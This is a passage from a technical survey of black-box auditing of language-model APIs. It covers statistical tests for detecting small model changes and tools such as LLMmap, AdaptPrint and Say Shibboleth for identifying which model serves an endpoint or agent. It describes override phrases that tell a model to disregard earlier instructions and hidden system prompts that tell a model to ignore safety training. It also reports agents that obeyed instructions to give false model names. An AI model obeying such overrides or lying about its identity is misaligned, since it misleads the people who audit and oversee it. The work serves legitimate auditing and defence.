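*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives some evidence for this explanation by comparing bfloat16 and float16 runs of TinyLlama-1.1B. On prompts where the two runs produced different text, their top-two token sets at the last layer were 99% aligned, but the runs ranked the same token first only 76% of the time. The numerical change mostly reordered the leading tokens and rarely brought in a new one.

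The support-mismatch test collects $n_1$ reference answers and later $n_2$ new ones. It reports a change if either sample contains a token that the other lacks. If nothing has changed, the false alarm rate is at most

$$k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_2}\right]$$

If the support has changed from $k_1$ tokens to $k_2$, and $m$ tokens belong to both, the probability of missing the change is at most

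$$\left(\frac{m}{k_1}\right)^{n_1}\left(\frac{m}{k_2}\right)^{n_2}$$

B3IT takes 50 reference answers and 3 new ones. With two tied tokens, the reference answers add almost nothing to the false alarm bound and the new ones add $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$, because all three are the same token a quarter of the time. Six new answers would lower the bound to about 3%. If the tie has collapsed to one token, the test misses this only if all 50 reference answers were that token, which has a probability of $2^{-50}$.

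Using several prompts helps only if the tester combines their results sensibly. The published pseudocode for B3IT reports a change as soon as any prompt shows a mismatch. With five independent two-way ties and three new answers each, that rule would raise a false alarm 76% of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculate the total variation distance for each of five prompts and take the average.

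Suppose each reference sample splits exactly in half. A broken tie gives a distance of 1/2. An unbroken tie gives 1/2 if the three new answers agree and 1/6 if they split two to one. If the tester reports a change when the average exceeds 0.4, a false alarm requires three matching answers on at least four of the five prompts, which happens 1.6% of the time. Fifteen answers to one perfectly even tie would give fewer false alarms still, but detecting a change would then depend on the change breaking that tie.

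For a two-way tie that collapses to one token, Chauvin and colleagues prove that with $n$ answers from each period, the false alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. An unbroken tie sometimes produces the same token $n$ times in a row, so the tester can't always distinguish it from a broken one. Applying the total variation inequality from the previous section to all $n$ answers together gives a minimum twice as high, $2^{-n}$. The support-mismatch test's bounds on the two rates add up to $5 \times 2^{-n}$, so another test could improve on it only by a constant factor. Because of this minimum, a tester can't decide reliably from a single answer even when the SNR grows without limit.

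### How well the assumptions hold

The calculations assume that the answers are independent, but serving noise isn't drawn independently for each request. The arithmetic is deterministic for a given batch shape, so Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the noise as a small set of arithmetic paths. In one of their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. In another, with 384-token texts, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at 54% of positions with a batch of 16 and at none with a batch of 32.

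Three requests sent together may all follow the same path and return the same token. The test would then report a broken tie when nothing has changed, and its false alarm rate could be far above 25%. Routing can make a shared path more likely. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the company's routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the first. Spreading the requests over time should help, though they could still mostly follow one path on a night with little traffic.

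Ties can also be uneven, as in the 992-to-8 split in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment. B3IT's search would usually discard a prompt like that, since three tries produce both tokens only 2.4% of the time. But it keeps a prompt with a 75–25 split more than half the time, and three new answers from such a prompt agree 44% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split.

Chauvin and colleagues restrict the theory to one output token because the dependence between successive tokens complicates the mathematics. Using one token also keeps the test cheap, but the tester must be able to see the first token the model generates, which is impossible if a provider hides the model's reasoning. For simplicity, the theory also treats a change as a small step in the weights. A new system prompt changes the input instead, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but it also moves the logits and can break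 a tie. Replacing the whole model is not a small step either, but the new model is unlikely to have the same ties. Harmless changes are harder to deal with because moving the model to different GPUs can also shift the logits enough to break a tie.

The assumption most likely to fail on the newest models is that the tester can set the temperature to zero. Even where providers accept the setting, it may not behave like the limit in the theorem. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that, in measurements on 93 endpoints, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature fell, but differed from that limit at exactly zero. He calls this difference a mystery. Exact ties between tokens may partly explain it, since a server breaks them at random just above zero but by a fixed rule at zero. Special code for temperature zero may also contribute.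 In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround for that case.

Some providers no longer let users set the temperature for some models. Anthropic's documentation tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the parameter out, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the gateway ignores it for Claude 5 Sonnet. According to a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, although GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off. If such a model samples at a temperature of 1, detecting a logit shift of 0.01 takes about 250,000 answers, even when the top two tokens are exactly tied.

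### Prompts that should stay stable

A tester who wants to identify a model needs prompts that don't react to tiny changes. LLMmap, for example, sends the same eight queries to every endpoint, according to *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing resold models.

In the two-token picture, an ideal identification prompt would give one token a lead of 5 in model A and the other token a lead of 5 in model B. At a low temperature, model A would almost always output the first token and model B the second, and a logit shift of 0.01 would make no visible difference. By the theorem, this prompt has an SNR close to zero for small changes, as identification requires. A border input would be a poor choice, because an unchanged model's answers to it vary between queries, and a slightly modified copy may always give the same answer.

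Identification prompts can also be reused on other models, but a border input found on one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input on another. Leshin and colleagues note that B3IT may have to search for new border inputs after each change it detects, because the change may have moved the points at which tokens tie. Their own monitor sends the same prompts to every endpoint.

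## Experiments on identifying a known model

LLMmap, an identification tool by Pasquini and colleagues (preprint 2024, USENIX Security 2025), sends a model eight questions and passes all the answers to a trained classifier. It uses several questions because no single one gets a different and stable answer from each of several dozen models. Later papers still use LLMmap as a baseline.

### Choosing eight questions

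Pasquini and colleagues started with a pool of about 50 questions. They wrote some by hand and had ChatGPT generate others like them. Many ask about the model itself, such as the size of its training set or the date of its last update. Models often make up the answer, but each tends to make up a different one, which is enough for a classifier to tell them apart.

Other questions make harmful requests, which developers train models to decline. The wording of the refusal varies between models. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, tends to restate the task it is declining, while GPT-4o does not. Refusals are also stable, because a model will normally decline such a request whatever role the system prompt gives it. Questions with an obvious moral or factual answer, such as whether racism is wrong, work similarly and produce more text to compare. A greeting that switches between French, English and Spanish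 shows which language a model replies in. Strings of random characters distinguish few models on their own but can help when combined with other questions.

Some questions include an override phrase, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The phrase is meant to cancel the hidden system prompt so that a model answers similarly in different applications. Adding an override phrase to a question about who created the model raised accuracy by 4%. Adding it to harmful requests had little effect on accuracy, since models refuse those requests anyway.

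The researchers used a greedy search to narrow 50 questions down to eight. They trained a classifier on each question alone, measured its accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training data, and kept the best question. They then tried each remaining question together with that one, kept the best addition, and continued until they had eight. This takes about 370 training runs, whereas trying every set of eight would take about 537 million. The search may miss the best set because it never drops a question it has picked.

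### The model's own name

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it, "What model are you?" Security testers call this banner grabbing, a term for reading the name that a network service sends when someone connects. Pasquini and colleagues found that only a small share of models, mostly open ones, could give their name or origin. Those that could usually gave only the name of their model family, such as Phi. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version.

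Many other models gave a wrong name. SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. This usually happens because the developer trained the model on text from another company's model, though a system prompt can also give a chatbot a different name.

Repeated questioning does not reliably identify a model. In *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025), one language model repeatedly questioned an application while another scored the replies, and a further model call then extracted a model name. The name was right 31.6% of the time. By family, the procedure identified Llama models in 41% of cases, Mixtral in 2% and Qwen in none.

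A model's answer about its own identity can help identify it even if the answer is false, as long as it is consistent, because LLMmap classifies the reply like any other text. Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gives Phi, so the answers distinguish two models in the same family. Google's Gemma models refuse to answer, using wording that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. "Who created you?" worked best among questions of this kind because system prompts affected the answer less than they affected answers to "What's your name?"

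### Training the classifier to ignore the configuration

LLMmap's classifier turns the eight questions and answers into a model name in four steps:

1. An existing text-embedding model converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.
2. The program joins the two lists for each question, and a trained layer compresses the result to 384 numbers.
3. A small attention network with three layers combines the eight compressed lists, so that each can change how the network uses the others. It gathers the result in one additional list of 384 numbers.
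4. In the closed-set version, a final layer turns that list into a score for each of the 42 models, and the highest score gives the answer.

The attention network can pick up combinations, such as a claim to be GPT-4 together with a particular style of refusal. It receives no information about the order of the questions, which carries no meaning here, and it accepts fewer than eight questions without retraining. The embedding model stays fixed, so only about 8 million parameters need training, which takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

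The training data come from simulated applications. Each one combines a model with a temperature between 0 and 1, a penalty on repeated words, and one of 60 system prompts, such as those for a banking adviser and a library assistant. One fifth of the applications also add retrieved documents or use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps. In one retrieval example, the question follows encyclopedia passages on chronic pain, the city of Utrecht and post-punk music, with an instruction to answer only from those passages.

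Pasquini and colleagues ran every model in 75 such configurations, collecting 600 answers per model and about 25,000 in total. Each model keeps the same label in every role, and all models appear in a similar mix of roles. Features that persist across roles therefore help the classifier predict the label, while features that reveal the role do not. The researchers tested the classifier on system prompts that were not in the training data, so it could not succeed by memorising prompts.

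The open-set version leaves out the final layer and uses the list of 384 numbers as the signature. Contrastive training pulls together signatures from the same model and pushes apart signatures from different models. For each set of eight answers, the researchers picked another set from the same model, usually in a different configuration, and one from a different model. The network learns to judge whether two sets of answers come from the same model, not to output one of 42 labels, so it can also compare models it never saw in training. The database holds one template for each known model, the average of its signatures.

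### LLMmap's results

On new simulated applications, the closed-set classifier named the right model 95.3% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. Guessing would give 2.4%. Accuracy was about 90% with only the three best questions and levelled off after eight. The open-set version was right 91% of the time for models in its training data.

To test the tool on new models, Pasquini and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the network on the other 41, and then added a template for the missing one. The tool recognised the new model 81% of the time on average, ranging from 72% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct to 88% for Llama-2-7b-chat. Each new model had a template, so these figures don't measure how well the tool rejects unknown models.

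The closed-set classifier was at least 90% accurate on 41 of the 42 models. The exception was Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. The classifier mostly confused it with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Abacus.AI made by fine-tuning Meta's model.

Smaug is one of six listed models that derive from another model on the list. The table gives the closed-set accuracy for each derivative and its parent.

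| Derivative | Accuracy | Parent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92% | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 92% | Llama-2-7b-chat | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Gradient-1048k | 93% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95% |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO | 97% | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 95% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | 97% | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 94% |
| Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B | 98% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95% |

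The classifier rarely confuses the two models in five of the six pairs, so shared ancestry alone doesn't explain the confusion. It seems to depend on how much the extra training changed the answers to these eight questions. If Smaug had not been on the list, the classifier would probably have identified an endpoint serving Smaug as Meta's model, and the reported accuracy for Meta's model would have been higher.

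*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a target model derives from a given source model, which would help a developer find altered copies of its own model. The method makes small alterations to each query and records how both models' replies change. It expresses each change relative to that model's average change, then compares the two models' changes for the same alteration. On the LeaFBench benchmark, it did better than earlier black-box methods that need no training.

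### Recognising a model from ordinary text

Identification can also work with ordinary prompts, though it takes more queries than with special questions. Pasquini and colleagues trained LLMmap's classifier on sets of 30 random prompts from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions such as rewriting a sentence or finding a synonym. With enough of these prompts, it still reached 90% accuracy. This makes identification hard to block. A filter that replaced refusals and any answer that mentioned a model or developer cut accuracy on the standard eight questions by more than half, but a provider can't filter ordinary requests without making the service useless.

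Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, showed that one ordinary answer is usually enough to identify which of five models wrote it. They gave the same everyday prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 answers per model to predict which model had written a text. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Each prediction used a single answer, whereas LLMmap uses eight.

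To find out where the signal lies, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
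| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the signal is in the choice of words. A simple classifier that counted single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. Among its strongest clues were "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The first token alone gave about 50%. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the answers were paraphrased or translated, which replaces most of the original words, so the models must also differ in what they choose to say. The classifiers in these rewriting tests were trained on rewritten text, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on original answers would recognise rewritten ones.

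The signal also persists when the requests change. With four open models, classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts scored between 88% and 99% on answers to another. An instruction to stay under 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and an instruction to use plain text lowered it to 91.4%.

Sampling settings were much harder to identify. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart two sampling methods on one Llama model, and their accuracy was between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers choosing among five temperatures reached 37.9%, where guessing would give 20%. This helps a tester who wants to identify the model, because the settings are usually hidden, but it also makes a model's style poor evidence of whether a provider has changed the settings.

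Models from one family are harder to separate. For the four sizes of Qwen2.5 between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could tell the 14-billion version from the 72-billion one 85.5% of the time, but from the 32-billion one only 63.1%. The headline figure therefore overstates how reliably a buyer could tell from a single text that they had received a different size of model from the one they paid for.

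In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues took the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and fine-tuned both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could then tell them apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The style that the classifier recognises therefore depends on the fine-tuning text at least as much as on the base model.

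The same thing may affect how a classifier labels models that aren't on its list. Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Phi-4, then left out each of the six in turn and gave its answers to a classifier trained on the other five. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when those models were left out. A result of "ChatGPT" from such a classifier is therefore weak evidence unless the tester can rule out models missing from the list.

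Methods that use ordinary text and methods that use special questions seem to fail in different cases. In Bhardwaj and Mishra's experiments, LLMmap, which uses special questions, was right 72% to 75% of the time, and a classifier trained on ordinary answers was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how many rounds of replies they used. A weighted average of the two sets of scores reached up to 86.5% accuracy. Adding the procedure that repeatedly asked for the model's name did not improve accuracy further.

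### Adapting the questions to the answers

All these classifiers learn from answers collected in advance. This is a problem when a real application has a long, unusual system prompt that shapes its answers more than the user's question does. *AdaptPrint* (August 2026) describes a method that starts from the application's own replies instead.

An auxiliary language model first writes a harmless question that suits the application, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question should have one sensible line of reasoning. A request for a romantic poem would produce too much variation even within one model, and a trivia question would get the same answer from nearly all of them. The method then compares the application with every candidate model in three ways:

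- **Direct probing** puts the same question to the candidates and compares their answers with the application's.
- **Continuation probing** cuts the application's answer at three points, gives each candidate the text up to the cut, and compares what it writes next with what the application wrote.
- **Follow-up probing** asks the application a second question based on its first answer, then gives the candidates the same conversation and compares the new answers.

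Suppose a hidden system prompt makes the application write in terse bullet points, while the candidates run with a neutral system prompt and would normally answer in paragraphs. A candidate that is given half of the terse answer is likely to continue in the same style, so more of the remaining difference between the candidate and the application comes from the model rather than the system prompt. In a preliminary test with four models, each model generally assigned a higher probability to its own earlier answers than the other three did.

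The method scores each comparison on similarity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, and on shared sequences of words, weighting the two equally. It then adds up the scores and names the candidate with the highest total. The main test used 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. With three initial questions, the method ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top three in 90.3%. With one initial question, it ranked the right model first in 56% to 66% of cases.

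LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test when its reference signatures came from a single general system prompt, which removes the variety LLMmap depends on. In a fairer comparison, the reference signatures came from the other system prompts in the test, and the list of candidates was limited to the 12 target models. LLMmap then scored 57.4%; ZeroPrint, which estimates how a model's answers respond to changes in the prompt, scored 78.2%; and the adaptive method scored 87.0%. The system prompts probably contributed to LLMmap's low score, since ten of the 18 came from public collections and were on average more than eight times as long as the six borrowed from LLMmap.

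The conversational steps account for only part of the improvement. Direct probing alone was right 61.6% of the time with all 27 candidates, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint with references from a general prompt. Adding the other two kinds of probing raised accuracy to 80.6%. Questions that suit the application also get past its filters more easily. Commercial and open filtering tools flagged up to half of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to manipulate the model. One tool classified LLMmap's questions as off-topic for the application in 133 of 144 cases, compared with 3 of the adaptive method's 54 questions.

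Whether the method identifies a particular model can depend on the similarity measure. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was the hardest model to identify, mainly because it writes long answers and the measure of shared word sequences penalises extra text. With a measure that ignored the extra length, the method identified it under 13 of the 18 system prompts, but using that measure for every model lowered overall accuracy to 32.4%.

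To reject models that aren't on the list, *AdaptPrint* names a model only if the gap between the two highest scores is large enough. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models but also discards more correct answers. The rule could fail to name a listed model if a close derivative is also on the list, since both may score almost equally well.

The paper also tests two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each at six sampling settings. The method named the original Llama first in 8 of the 12 cases, and the paper counts these as successes. In LLMmap's evaluation, giving Smaug the name of its parent counted as an error, so the two accuracy figures use opposite scoring rules for fine-tuned models.

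The adaptive method must query the candidate models again for every target, because they respond to text that the target has just written. LLMmap, by contrast, can store its signatures and reuse them. With three initial questions and 27 candidates, an adaptive test takes six queries to the application and 405 to the candidates. This cost about four cents per target, but the tester needs working access to every model on the list.

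### Identifying the model behind an agent

A language model can run as an agent, meaning that a program called a harness lets it execute commands and call other services to pursue a goal. A tester who operates one of those services sees the agent's requests but can't question the model.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, study how defenders can identify the model driving an automated attack. They built decoy services that appear to hold something the agent is looking for and require certain information before releasing it. Some request the model's name, as if this were a normal part of opening a connection. Some also require short written texts, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change.

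The experiments cover 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in several harnesses and on seven kinds of task. A simple rule takes the first valid declared model name that isn't on a list of common false ones. For the written texts, a classifier counts short sequences of letters, averages the counts over a run, and finds the known model with the most similar profile. Like LLMmap's open-set version, the classifier can add a new model without retraining.

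The declared names alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the service. Writing style alone did so in 45% of runs on one service and 54% on another. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues combined the two by using the declared name if there was a valid one and the writing style otherwise, which gave 91% and 92%. The combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when they left one harness or one kind of task out of the training data. Most of it came from the declared names, with style adding three points on one service and two on the other.

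This success is surprising because the same kind of evidence did so badly with chatbots. One possible reason is that an agent can sometimes find its model's name in its own configuration. The rule for picking a name also matters, since it was right in 89% of runs, while the first name an agent gave was right in 76%. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, and in 25% it gave both a true and a false one. In one run, an agent based on Grok 4.6 first called itself GPT-4o, later gave its true name once, and used 69 different names and spellings in all.

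Thirteen of the 15 models falsely identified themselves as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, and 12 as GPT-4o. Providers no longer served either model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data or that developers trained the newer models on the older ones' output. Almost none of the false names belonged to another of the 15 models, so a list of known false names could filter out most of them.

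Declared names become unreliable when someone tells the agent to lie. The researchers instructed six models to give the name of a particular model that was not among the 15. The agents obeyed in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name. Accuracy from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Both writing-style figures are higher than the 45% and 54% in the main experiment, but they cover only six models and one kind of task.

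The proposed remedy is to accept a declared name only if the defender has a stored profile for that model, and to rely on writing style otherwise. This raised accuracy when models were instructed to lie from 8% to 79%, but it worked in this experiment because all three false names belonged to models without a profile. An attacker who chose the name of a model with a profile would get past the check, and the defender would have to compare the declared name with the writing style to detect the lie.

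In a separate experiment with four harnesses, the researchers identified the harness in 92% of runs from signs such as how long it waited for a slow reply. This can matter for other tests, since a change in an agent's behaviour may come from the harness rather than the model. The paper also reviews work on agents that visit websites, including a study that identified which of 14 models an agent used from the actions and timings a site recorded.

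### Accuracy on other lists and settings

LLMmap's accuracy was 95% in its developers' test, 72% to 75% in Bhardwaj and Mishra's, and 37% or 57% in *AdaptPrint*. The models, system prompts and reference data all changed between these tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the differences. Bhardwaj and Mishra followed LLMmap's procedure closely but wrote 60 system prompts of their own because the original collection was not fully available. The 95% figure applies to 42 particular models in applications that resemble the simulated ones. Even the system prompts that the developers held back for testing came from the same collection of 60 as those used in training.

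The simulations also assume that one model answers every question. Bhardwaj and Mishra point out that a commercial application may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, or have one model edit another's output. LLMmap's eight answers would then come from a mixture of models that has no label. *AdaptPrint* also assumes that the model stays the same during each session. Its two questions to the application are on the same topic, so they are more likely to reach the same model, but the paper leaves a proper study of routing to future work.

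LLMmap's published list is from 2024, and its only closed models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues were treating an agent's claim to be "GPT-4o" or "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" as a sign that the name was false. Retraining is quick once the data exist, but adding a model to the closed-set version requires another 600 answers under varied configurations.

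## Experiments on detecting small changes

To measure how well a test detects changes, researchers alter a model they control by a known amount. They then run the test many times, comparing the original with the altered version to measure the test's power, and comparing the original with itself to measure the false alarm rate. The alterations range from storing the weights in 4 bits to a single step of further training.

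### Matching replies position by position

The equality test of Gao and colleagues measures the distance between two sets of replies with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two replies are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the test pads shorter replies with a special token. The MMD adds the average match within the reference to the average match within the endpoint's replies, then subtracts twice the average match between the two:

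$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

If the two distributions are equal, the three averages are the same and the MMD is zero. The test compares replies only with other replies to the same prompt.

Suppose the reference gives "The lake" and "The river", and the endpoint gives "A lake" and "A river". The two replies within each sample match in one position, so both within-sample averages are 1. Between the samples, two of the four pairings share the second word and two share nothing, which averages 0.5. The MMD estimate is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Four replies are far too few to conclude anything. Two of the three ways to divide them into two pairs give an MMD of 1, so the p-value is 67%.

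In the main simulations, the reference was a model at 32-bit precision. The alternatives were the same model in 16, 8 or 4 bits, or with a watermark that makes it favour certain tokens so that the provider can recognise its text. The 25 prompts asked the model to continue snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages. Replies were sampled at a temperature of 1 and limited to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt from each version and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these alternatives. A test that counts only identical replies had a power of 4% to 5% against quantization and watermarking on the same kind of prompts, because long replies almost never repeat.

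Power varies widely between models, which the median does not show. The table gives the power of the Hamming test against three alterations for individual models, including three that Gao and colleagues added to the five used for the headline figure.

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
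| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

False alarm rates were between 4% and 7%, so the test could not distinguish the 8-bit Gemma from the original. It also had low power against 16-bit copies, and this rose only slowly with more replies. Tests that count identical replies eventually reached full power against the 16-bit copies. The difference between 32 and 16 bits therefore affects the replies, but mostly in ways that a comparison by position misses.

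Detection also depends on the prompts. With snippets from English Wikipedia alone, the test detected 4-bit quantization 49% of the time and 8-bit quantization 11% of the time. With French snippets, it detected both every time. An auditor who tests only in English could pass an endpoint that has become worse in other languages.

To test fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, which keeps each step small. After one pass through the data, or 42 steps, the test had more than 50% power, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia snippets. Fine-tuning on one subject thus detectably changes answers about another, so a tester doesn't need to guess what the provider trained on.

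Different models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared them by matching characters instead of tokens. This made the test weaker. Its power to detect the 8-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, though using five times as many replies raised it to 96%. Swapped models were still easy to detect. The test had 100% power for every pair among 13 models except pairs within the Llama family, where power ranged from 53% to 100%.

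### Ranking each reply against a local copy

The Hamming test treats the reference model as a second source of text, but an auditor who has downloaded that model can also compute the probability the model assigns to any reply. Gao and colleagues tried several tests that use these probabilities, and the best of them beat the Hamming test only when there were fewer than about 1,000 replies. Auditors want to work in that range because they pay for every reply.

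Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It needs one text reply per prompt from the endpoint and no logprobs. It also needs the logits of a local copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models with public weights. *AgentProv* (2026) calls the test "grey-box" because it requires log-probabilities from the local copy, but the test is black-box if the term refers to what the endpoint reveals.

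The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times, then uses the local copy to score all 101 replies. For each token in a reply, the auditor looks up its rank in the local copy's predictions, where 1 is the most probable token, and takes the natural logarithm. The reply's score is the average of these logarithms. A four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores 1.10/4, or about 0.27. The researchers also tried four other scores, such as the reply's log-likelihood, but the average log-rank separated models best.

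Next, the auditor works out what share of the 100 local replies scored lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint serves the advertised model, its reply is just another draw from the same distribution, so this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a substitute tends to choose tokens that the original finds improbable, the shares crowd towards 1. The auditor repeats this for $n$ prompts, sorts the shares as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$, and measures how far they are from evenly spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

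$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Ordinary prompts that each appear only once are hard for a dishonest provider to recognise as a test. Because such a provider might send only some requests to the substitute model, the researchers measured the test's power at every diverted share from none to all and reported the area under the resulting curve, which equals the average power. They call this area an AUC, but it is not the ROC AUC. A test that detected nothing beyond its 5% of false alarms would score 0.05.

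| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, Hamming test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, Hamming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test was better at detecting the 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies, and the rank test's scores for Mistral and Gemma were what false alarms alone would produce. On programming prompts, the rank test's score for the 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.14, below the Hamming test's 0.17.

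Both tests much more easily detected hidden system prompts with instructions to ignore safety training. The rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the Hamming test between 0.75 and 0.82. Both tests can therefore detect a change that matters a great deal for safety but miss an 8-bit copy.

Both tests used 100 replies from the endpoint, but the comparison was uneven. The rank test also used 10,000 local replies and the local copy's probabilities. The Hamming test used 10 prompts with 10 replies each, which is less than half as many replies per side as in the original simulations.

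A third test in the paper shows why scores have to be ranked separately for each prompt. It used the same scores as the rank test but pooled them across all prompts before comparing the endpoint with the local copy. This test scored only 0.02 on the 4-bit Gemma, probably because scores vary so much between prompts that pooling hides a small shift. It was also far too conservative, raising false alarms in at most 0.4% of trials when the nominal rate was 5%.

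Formatting is less likely to mislead the rank test than the Hamming test. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. The Hamming test reported a difference in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space. The rank test reported a difference in 19% of trials without this correction.

*Betting against the simulator* (2026) also uses a local copy but lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Using the betting approach from anytime-valid testing, the auditor bets on differences between the endpoint's reply and the local copy's replies to the same prompt. The auditor favors prompts on which it has won bets, with a bonus for prompts it has rarely tried. The experiment used an 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B as the advertised model, with 4-bit and 3-bit copies and a smaller Qwen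 as substitutes. False alarms occurred in at most 5.3% of runs, close to the intended 5%, even though the auditor chose prompts based on earlier results. When the auditor compared the endpoint's reply with local replies to a random prompt instead of the same one, every run ended in a false alarm.

### A graded set of changes

Quantized copies and swapped models show only whether a test can detect a few particular changes. To measure how small a change a test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues introduced a benchmark called TinyChange in their logprob paper. It makes 58 variants of a model, arranged in series where each step doubles the size of the change.

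| Change | Smallest | Largest | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Removing the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of weights | All weights | 11 |
| Removing random weights | 1/1,024 of weights | All weights | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

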